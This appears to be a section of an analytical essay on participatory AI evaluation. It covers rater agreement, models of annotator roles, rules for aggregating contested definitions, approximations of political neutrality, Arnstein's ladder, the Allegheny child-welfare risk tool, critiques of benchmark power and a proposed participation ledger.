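In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten experts rated each transcript of a simulated counselling session in Japanese. On four measures, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was between 0.20 and 0.26 for a single expert and between 0.79 and 0.84 for the averaged ratings. On a fifth measure, it was 0.03 for a single expert and 0.30 for the averaged ratings. The study treats the averaged figures as descriptive only, because different experts rated different transcripts.

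A high reliability figure for a panel's average rating means that a similar panel would produce similar averages. Readers can easily mistake it for evidence that the panel's members agree, so anyone who publishes it should also publish the figure for a single rater.

Jafari and colleagues object that an average may match nobody's judgment. If A gives a reply 4 and C gives it 2, the average is 3, a score neither thinks is right. Most compromises are nobody's first choice, so this alone doesn't rule out averaging, but A and C never agreed to this compromise.

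### What a participant's judgment counts for

Whether disagreement is a problem depends on why the evaluator involved the participants. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people whose ratings companies use to train language models. The same roles apply to people who help define or score an evaluation.

Under the extension model, annotators should answer as the designers would. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote of one project that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they chose annotators partly for agreeing with them. Under the evidence model, annotators tell the designers something they didn't know, such as what dose is safe or what a community finds offensive. Under the authority model, a group of annotators has some right to settle the question because of whom they represent, even if the designers think they are wrong.

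| Model | Whom to ask | What disagreement suggests | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Somebody has misunderstood the designers | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Somebody is mistaken | A single verdict, often by majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The community is divided | Report the share who hold each view |
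| Authority | A random or representative group | Members have different legitimate preferences | A fair procedure, such as a vote |

Agreement statistics therefore make sense for extension and for evidence about facts. They are inappropriate when the raters represent a divided public, because near-perfect agreement would suggest that the sample was too narrow. An ICC of 0.087 is a serious problem if there is a fact about how clearly a chatbot should disclaim expertise, but much less of a problem if psychiatrists want different things from chatbots.

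Coyne thinks many projects mix the models without noticing. A company can't coherently invite people as representatives of the public and then remove those who disagree with its staff. Vague instructions cause similar confusion. If a company asks annotators whether a reply is "harmless", one may answer according to company policy, another by her own standards and a third by what most people would think. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why annotators agree so little. A company can avoid the problem by wording the question for the role, for instance "Which best fits company policy?" or "Would most people find this offensive?"

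The two image projects gave participants different roles. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* treats participants as individual experts on their own experience, which fits the evidence model. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* cites Coyne's authority model to justify relying on one lead per community. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has authority just by being an annotator, so the lead's authority has to come from the months spent consulting the community.

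Coyne recommends splitting a task into parts and choosing a decision-making model for each. A company might ask pharmacists whether a dose is correct, ask a cross-section of the public whether a joke is offensive, and decide for itself how chatty its product should be. This is sensible, but people can also disagree about whether a question is one for experts, the public or the company. Someone who believes there is a medically correct way for a chatbot to say it isn't an expert won't accept a vote on it.

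### Five ways to settle a definition

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Ten participants consider three criteria for an acceptable reply, and nine endorse criterion A, six endorse B and four endorse C. An evaluator checks 100 replies and finds that 10 fail only A, 20 fail only B, 30 fail only C, and 40 fail none. A reply passes if it meets every criterion that counts.

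| Rule | Criteria that count | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Near-consensus (at least nine of ten) | A | 90% |
| Majority | A and B | 70% |
| Every proposed criterion | A, B and C | 40% |

The replies and the participants' opinions are the same in every row. If the rule were strict unanimity, no criterion would remain, so every reply would pass.

Keeping only the criteria that participants agree on, as the rubric project did, gives a definition that hardly anyone rejects and tends to make the evaluation easier to apply. But when a reply has to meet every criterion, dropping one can never lower the pass rate, so a company that insists on consensus will get a score at least as high as it would if it also kept disputed criteria. A single stubborn participant may also be able to remove a criterion that matters a great deal to the others.

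A majority vote gives each person equal weight and produces an answer even when people still disagree. Coyne notes that losers have more reason to accept a majority's decision when there are many votes on different issues, since they may win the next one, but this doesn't help a minority that loses every time. If the four who endorse C are the only disabled participants, a majority vote will discard the views they came to share.

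A majority can also be good evidence about a fact. If 11 people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If each has a 40% chance instead, that falls to about 25%. A vote among the arthritis specialists who overlooked fatigue would have confirmed the omission.

A designated representative can produce a coherent standard and explain it. She can also weigh together considerations that a vote would treat separately. But outsiders see only one opinion, so they may not be able to tell how divided the community is. In the invented example, a representative who cares about A and C would give a pass rate of 60%, while one who cares about A and B would give 70%.

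Building a separate measure for each group avoids forcing a minority to accept the majority's definition. Suppose the six who endorse B and the four who endorse C are separate groups, and each decides by majority vote. The six adopt A and B, and the four adopt A and C. The groups' pass rates are similar, at 70% and 60%, but only 40 of the 100 replies satisfy both groups. Somebody must also decide who belongs to which group, and members of the same group may still disagree.

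The evaluator can also publish a separate score for each of several definitions. This is most useful for comparing systems, because the ranking can depend on the definition, and a single published ranking would hide that. If a second chatbot has 35 replies that fail only B and 65 that fail nothing, it scores higher than the first under near-consensus (100% to 90%) and when every criterion counts (65% to 40%), but lower under majority rule (65% to 70%).

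Jafari and colleagues propose something similar for experts, who would declare their clinical framework before rating so that each score can be linked to a framework. A crisis line could then give more weight to the framework that suits its callers. The developer of a general chatbot can't do this, because they don't know whether the next user is curious or desperate. Jafari and colleagues also suggest sending replies that experts disagree about to a human reviewer.

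I think publishing separate scores is the best default when values conflict, provided the company announces in advance which score will decide whether it releases the product. Without that announcement, the company can publish several scores and still leave the basis for its decision unclear, and its marketing department will quote the most favorable one. Choosing the deciding score still means choosing one definition over the others, but announcing it lets critics see the choice.

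### Political neutrality, eight ways

Many people want chatbots to be politically neutral, but few agree on what that would involve. Even in the small New York workshops, participants disagreed over whether labels like "MAGA" erase people. Nguyen and colleagues report that participants also argued about neutral wording. One wanted AI systems to stay neutral like a tool, while another wanted them to follow professional ethics as a service provider would. A third said neutrality is itself political, because the systems condemn past genocides but describe current conflicts in balanced terms.

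*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring any political viewpoint over others. It argues that no system can fully achieve this, because a moderate position is still a position and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) adds an argument from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect can't all hold at once. He thought neutrality of effect was plainly impossible, because a society's institutions always make some ways of life easier to adopt than others.

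Fisher and colleagues therefore describe eight approximations. Each implies a different test, as a question about whether to raise the minimum wage illustrates:

| Approximation | What would pass |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer |
| Avoidance | It offers related facts without answering |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all the reasonable views |
| Output transparency | It may take a side if it labels the answer as biased |
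| Uniform neutrality | It gives everyone much the same answer |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own leanings |
| System transparency | The developer documents the model's leanings |
| Neutrality through diversity | Different models on the market give different answers |

A model can't do well on every test of neutrality. If it gives conservatives and liberals the same answer, it fails the test of reflective neutrality, and if it matches its answers to each group's views, it fails the test of uniform neutrality. Each approximation of neutrality also has drawbacks. Refusing to answer could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Pluralism requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable, and it can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one.

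The researchers tested part of this scheme on models that have since been replaced. They chose the desired behaviour themselves and call the choice subjective. For 48 statements based on the UN's declaration of human rights, they wanted a direct answer. GPT-4o gave one 64.6% of the time, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases, which counted against it. Claude would have scored higher if the researchers had wanted pluralism on every political question, since at most 35.4% of GPT-4o's answers could have been pluralistic. GPT-4o also labelled all the answers, including its own, and a human check of a small sample found 75% agreement.

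### When a government asks for neutrality

Governments have chosen definitions too. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told US agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This rule is largely about developers' intent, which an evaluator can't test from a model's answers alone. Fisher and colleagues observe that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intent. An agency could more easily check whether a developer has disclosed its instructions to the model, but that would test transparency, and a model with a strong slant could pass.

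China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold core socialist values. A chatbot that presented several reasonable views on one-party rule would score well on a test of pluralism but probably poorly on a test of compliance with those rules.

In the United States, a government that imposed a definition on all chatbots could violate the First Amendment. Fisher and colleagues point out that the amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals'. A rule about what agencies buy is narrower, since companies can still sell other models to everybody else. But a large customer's definition may spread if developers don't want to maintain two versions.

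Coyne assigns political controversy to the authority model, so he would want binding input from a representative public. His example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. He accepts that who won is a matter of fact, but thinks that whether the model should engage with the question is a matter of democratic legitimacy. An evaluator who follows him should score separately how often the model answers and how often its answers are true. A public panel could set the target for how often the model answers, but could not decide which answers are true.

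## Does taking part give outsiders control over the result?

A public panel that set such a target would have real power, because the developer would have to accept its decision. Most people who have helped with AI evaluations so far have had much less power. OpenAI never showed its 1,000 participants the final proposals, and the New York workshops gave nobody authority over the definition of erasure.

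Critics charge that such consultation often benefits the organisers more than the participants. The organisers can say they asked the public, which makes choices they had already made look publicly approved. Mona Sloane and her colleagues warned of such "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) lists related worries, including that there is little evidence that participants in machine-learning projects have been equal partners.

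### Influence and control

In 1969, Sherry Arnstein published a ladder of eight rungs that ranks how much power citizens have over a public programme. On the bottom two (manipulation and therapy), officials only try to educate or calm people. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people may speak but officials decide whether to listen. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), citizens can bargain with officials or make the decisions themselves.

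OpenAI's survey about its Model Spec counts as consultation. The working group that defined "thriving" for Turn2us comes close to partnership, since clients, staff and academics shared the power to define it. An expert who writes her own test on Weval has full control over that test only.

The ladder works less well when one person has different amounts of power over different decisions, because no single rung describes them all. The leads of the disability organisations were completely free to rate a picture 1 or 5, but researchers chose the scale and decided which predicted ratings would let a picture through the filter.

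*Reimagining Data Work* (2026), a study of annotation workshops, separates some of these decisions: defining the labels, designing the labelling interface, choosing the data, applying the labels, resolving disagreements, deciding how to use the results and organising the work. Annotators usually only apply the labels. The workshops also gave participants time to discuss which AI applications the data should and shouldn't be used for.

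If a crowdworker marks a chatbot's sentence as demeaning, the chatbot's total of such sentences goes up by one, so she has some influence on the result. But she has no say over whether sentences like that should affect the score. A reasonable test of whether annotation counts as participation is whether annotators can affect at least one decision besides the label. Most paid annotation would fail this test.

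### How much say do participants usually get?

Delgado, Madaio and Yang (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, analysed recent research and interviewed 12 AI researchers and practitioners. They found that participation was largely consultative. Teams asked for "discrete inputs from stakeholders on isolated aspects of AI systems", as an overview by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts it. For example, a team might ask patients about the wording of a chatbot's warnings, but not about whether the clinic should have a chatbot.

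Delgado and colleagues want teams to stop treating participation as either full control or a sham, to state what it is for, and to choose methods that fit that purpose. Many teams would find it difficult to state the purpose. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes several overlapping goals for participatory AI and no single shared one. A company that wanted better data and a community that wanted a veto can therefore disagree about whether the same project succeeded.

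More recent figures appear better. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 participatory AI projects worldwide. Communities led 39 of them, while 26 involved co-design, 22 involved participatory governance and only six were public consultations.

Mushkani included a project only if public documents described some way for participants to influence decisions, and left out user testing without such influence. Many of the projects that Delgado and colleagues called consultative might not have qualified, so these figures don't show that consultation has become rare since 2023. A documented way to influence decisions also doesn't show that anyone's input changed them.

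The catalogue also records where in a project people take part. Participants helped formulate the problem in 85 projects. They took part in governance in 72 and evaluation in 57, but in model training in only 16 and model development in nine. (A project can count under several headings.) Evaluation is therefore one of the more open stages, at least among documented projects. But the evaluation heading doesn't distinguish between people who rated outputs and people who decided what to rate. Mushkani also warns that the catalogue isn't a census. The searches relied mainly on English and German sources, and North America and Europe account for half of the records.

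### A risk score for families

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines a case in which the people with the most at stake seem to have had no part. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores a family's risk when somebody calls the county's hotline to report suspected child maltreatment.

The county regarded its process as a model of responsible practice. It held a competitive tender, commissioned an ethics review, and had outside researchers evaluate the process and the tool's impact. In an FAQ, it called community engagement a priority and counted six meetings about the project.

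The process evaluation lists caseworkers, supervisors, agency leaders, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as stakeholders. Pandey and Saxena found no document that lists the scored families as participants. At community meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters replied that it used only data the county already owned.

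The evaluations measured how accurately the tool predicted risk and how it affected racial disparities in the reports the county chose to pursue. One independent study found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children, and that workers used their judgment to reduce this to 9%. The ethics reviewers also focused on accuracy, and found it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate instrument.

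Families had a different objection. They said the tool treated poverty as a sign that parents might harm their children. Measuring accuracy can't resolve this objection, because using signs of poverty may well improve the tool's predictions if poor families come to the attention of child-welfare services more often. The families were disputing what should count as risk, which is a conceptual question, and the evaluations could settle only operational ones.

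Pandey and Saxena call this mechanism the "legibility trap". An agency can answer only for what it has recorded, and it sets the categories for its records, such as attendance counts and accuracy, before any meeting. A worry about data security fits these categories, but a demand not to use the tool goes unrecorded, even if every official acts in good faith.

The evidence for this is weaker than the theory's confident wording suggests. Pandey and Saxena analysed documents, eight of them about Allegheny. A document that records six meetings but not what people said at them can't show that nobody mentioned poverty. They planned to include one community-produced document for each of the three cases, but their list has none for Allegheny. They took the families' objection from a separate study published in 2019.

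Vaithianathan, who co-wrote that study, was also first author on the 2017 report about how the tool was developed, so at least one person closely involved with the tool had heard the objection by the time of the study. But as Pandey and Saxena read it, the county's 2024 evaluation still considered only accuracy and racial disparities. The families could raise the question with researchers, but that didn't make it part of what the county measured.

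### Who gains from benchmarks?

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, make a similar complaint about AI research as a whole. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. High scores on well-known benchmarks bring prestige, citations, trust and customers, so researchers work to raise them.
2. Wealthy laboratories are best placed to reach the top scores and to turn everyone's improvements into products.
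3. A few elite institutions create most of the popular benchmarks.
4. Everyone else therefore works on terms they didn't set, for gains that mostly go elsewhere.

Branford and Kraft draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described several "faces" of oppression, and find four of them in benchmarking. Researchers suffer exploitation when others take the benefits of their work, marginalisation when they can't afford to compete, and powerlessness when they take part without authority over the rules. Cultural imperialism occurs when one group's standard is treated as everyone's. Branford and Kraft accept that no single actor created the competition for high scores and that most researchers mean well. They call the injustice avoidable because powerful companies could change the system but haven't.

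The first premise is easy to believe, since companies have taken risks for a better score. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and kept its funding secret until it announced a model that did well on it. Its promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. These cases show how much companies value scores, but not how often they cheat. Branford and Kraft acknowledge that widespread misconduct is hard to prove.

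The second premise is only partly right. A large laboratory can afford more computing power, but public benchmarks help an unknown laboratory show that its model is as good as a famous one. Without them, customers might rely even more on reputation. Branford and Kraft don't compare the present system with one that has no public benchmarks.

The evidence cited for the third point is an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones. This is fair evidence about question-answering benchmarks, but weak evidence about benchmarks in general.

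Branford and Kraft also cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half used a contested definition or none, and slightly under half reported no evidence of validity. They conclude that many benchmarks are "largely useless", which goes too far. Even a careful definition of hate speech is contested, and a test that nobody has shown to be valid may still work.

Although anyone can publish a benchmark, very few people can get the field to care about it. Speakers of a neglected language could write an excellent test of how well chatbots handle it, and control what it measures, the questions and the marking. But if no major developer runs the test, they have no effect on what gets built. Even citizen control, the top rung of Arnstein's ladder, doesn't remove this limit.

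Open participation can also serve the companies. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Branford and Kraft report sarin and Bao's criticism that such platforms are falsely marketed as democratic, since companies use the free votes to improve their products and voters have no room to deliberate or dissent. They would prefer projects in which the people who do the work also get the benefits, but don't describe one that has done this.

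### When advice is enough

The arthritis patients who joined the OMERACT conference in 2002 couldn't force anyone to measure fatigue. Fatigue still entered the core set of outcomes because the specialists valued what the patients told them. Outsiders can improve a measure by giving advice, even if they have no authority over it.

Pandey and Saxena say a single counterexample would refute their argument: a well-designed process that gave a community real accountability over a public-sector AI system without legal authority from outside. They found none. OMERACT doesn't qualify because it didn't involve such a system, and in one respect it fits their theory. The patients asked for an addition to a list, which the specialists could accept without giving anything up. Advice is likely to have much less effect when following it would mean abandoning the project.

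Full control also takes a lot of time. The 23 participants in New York gave two hours each, or 46 hours in total, and the researchers paid them $1,725. If ten people instead had authority over the definition and met for two hours every week for a year, their 1,040 hours would cost $39,000 at the same hourly rate. A large company could easily afford this, but someone with two jobs and small children may not have 104 free hours, even if paid. The panel would tend to consist of people with time to spare, who might be less representative than a group that met once.

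People who fight for influence without pay or staff can wear themselves out. Tawana Petty, who spent years organising against facial recognition in Detroit, described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena cite her remark as evidence that repeatedly asking people to testify without answering them harms them by wearing down their capacity to act politically. One person's exhaustion can't establish that general claim, though it's easy to see why exhausted people stop coming to meetings.

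*Reimagining Data Work* suggests giving people opportunities at many points and letting them choose how deeply to get involved. This seems right, as long as participants have a real choice. A company that offers only a ten-minute survey shouldn't conclude that the public wanted no more than that. It should also tell people in advance which decisions are still open. A limited role is easier to defend when the company wants people's knowledge than when it owes them a say in the decision.

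### Payment, refusal and reasons

Organisers have tried payment more often than any other remedy. The organisers of the New York workshops, DeepMind's focus groups and the Turn2us project all paid participants. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) examined public documents from four participatory urban planning projects and found payment terms for only one. The organisers of the other three may have paid people without saying so.

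Payment lets people who couldn't otherwise afford it take part, but it doesn't give them influence. Companies pay annotators too, and Branford and Kraft note that annotators who depend on the income and work under strict instructions tend to reproduce the client's view of what is right.

A right to refuse goes further, and some cities have tried versions of it for surveillance technology. Oakland's city council may approve such technology only after considering a recommendation from the city's Privacy Advisory Commission and deciding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit Oakland with four things that Allegheny lacked: a binding power to refuse that was written into law before any consultation began, a review body outside the agency under review, a burden of proof on the agency, and annual reports.

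The power to refuse lies with the elected council, however. According to the passage that Pandey and Saxena quote, the council must consider the commission's advice but need not follow it. The commission also had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had withheld documents the commission had requested. Detroit passed a similar law in 2021 that requires a public hearing and a council vote, but the police can bypass the vote in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves.

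Neither law gives anyone a veto over how an evaluation defines its target. The disability organisations come slightly closer to having one, because they control access to the photo libraries they built. A stronger right would let such an organisation withdraw its ratings if a company used them for a purpose the organisation hadn't agreed to, such as advertising a model as "approved by disabled people".

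Organisers could also publish their reasons for rejecting proposals. OpenAI has done part of this by reporting that it set aside some of the public's suggestions on principle or because they weren't feasible. Pandey and Saxena want public agencies to record dissent and demands that a system not be deployed. Under that rule, Allegheny County would have had to record the objection about poverty and answer it. The county could still have rejected the objection, perhaps with a stock sentence, but families, journalists and judges would have had a written answer to challenge.

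### One complaint about a footpath

Mushkani's Participation Ledger combines several of these remedies. It is a proposed set of linked records that connects what a participant said with what the developers changed, and with tests that show whether the change lasted. Mushkani follows one complaint through it, from an invented workshop where residents use an image generator to picture a new waterfront promenade:

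1. Participants notice that the pictures leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. A facilitator records this as a "contribution", along with the prompt, the participants' reasons, and the terms on consent, privacy and payment.
2. The developers alter a shared prompt template and add a rule that outputs must show ramps and continuous paths. They record this as a "change" and link it to the contribution.
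3. They attach a "test of change", which consists of a fixed set of prompts and a rubric that participants have defined for scoring accessibility.
4. Version 1 of the model passes the test, and the organisation running the consultation switches on image generation.
5. Version 2 fails the same test. The facilitator, who also acts as the community's "steward", issues a "capability voucher" that pauses image generation in that organisation's tool.
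6. The developers fix the problem and the model passes again, so the pause ends.
7. The people who contributed the test receive a "participation credit", which the organisation can convert into payment without revealing their names.

The third step matters most for evaluation. In an ordinary workshop, the complaint would end up in a report, and the problem could return in the next version of the model without anybody noticing. Here the participants' definition of an accessible path becomes a test that the developers must run on every new version, so the participants don't have to come back each time.

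But the people who noticed the missing paths can't pause anything. In the example, only the facilitator can, and the facilitator may not use a wheelchair. The voucher works only inside an organisation that has agreed to honour it, or whose contract with the supplier requires it. Other customers could keep using the failing version.

The ledger also depends on honest entries. It would chain records together so that people could detect later tampering, but they still couldn't see a complaint that nobody entered. Mushkani suggests that stewards could co-sign changes, or block a release that has no linked test. He also warns that people might submit poor tests to collect credits, that organisations might fill in the fields without sharing any power, and that a detailed record of who complained could expose those people to retaliation.

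Nobody has yet used the ledger in a working public service. Mushkani has checked that sample entries fit the data format and has drafted interview questions to find out whether institutions could enforce it. None of the four urban planning projects had fully documented links between contributions and changes. Unlike payment and legal approval requirements, which have some record of use, vouchers and credits have only been proposed.

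The families in Allegheny County would be a harder case for the idea than the footpath. Part of their objection could become a test of change, in which an evaluator invents pairs of families who differ only in whether they have received public benefits, and fails the tool if their scores differ. The county would have to agree that this counts as a failure, which is the point in dispute. And if some families object to any risk score at all, no version of the tool could pass a test of that objection. Those families would need a voucher that switches the tool off, and the county would have to promise beforehand to honour it.
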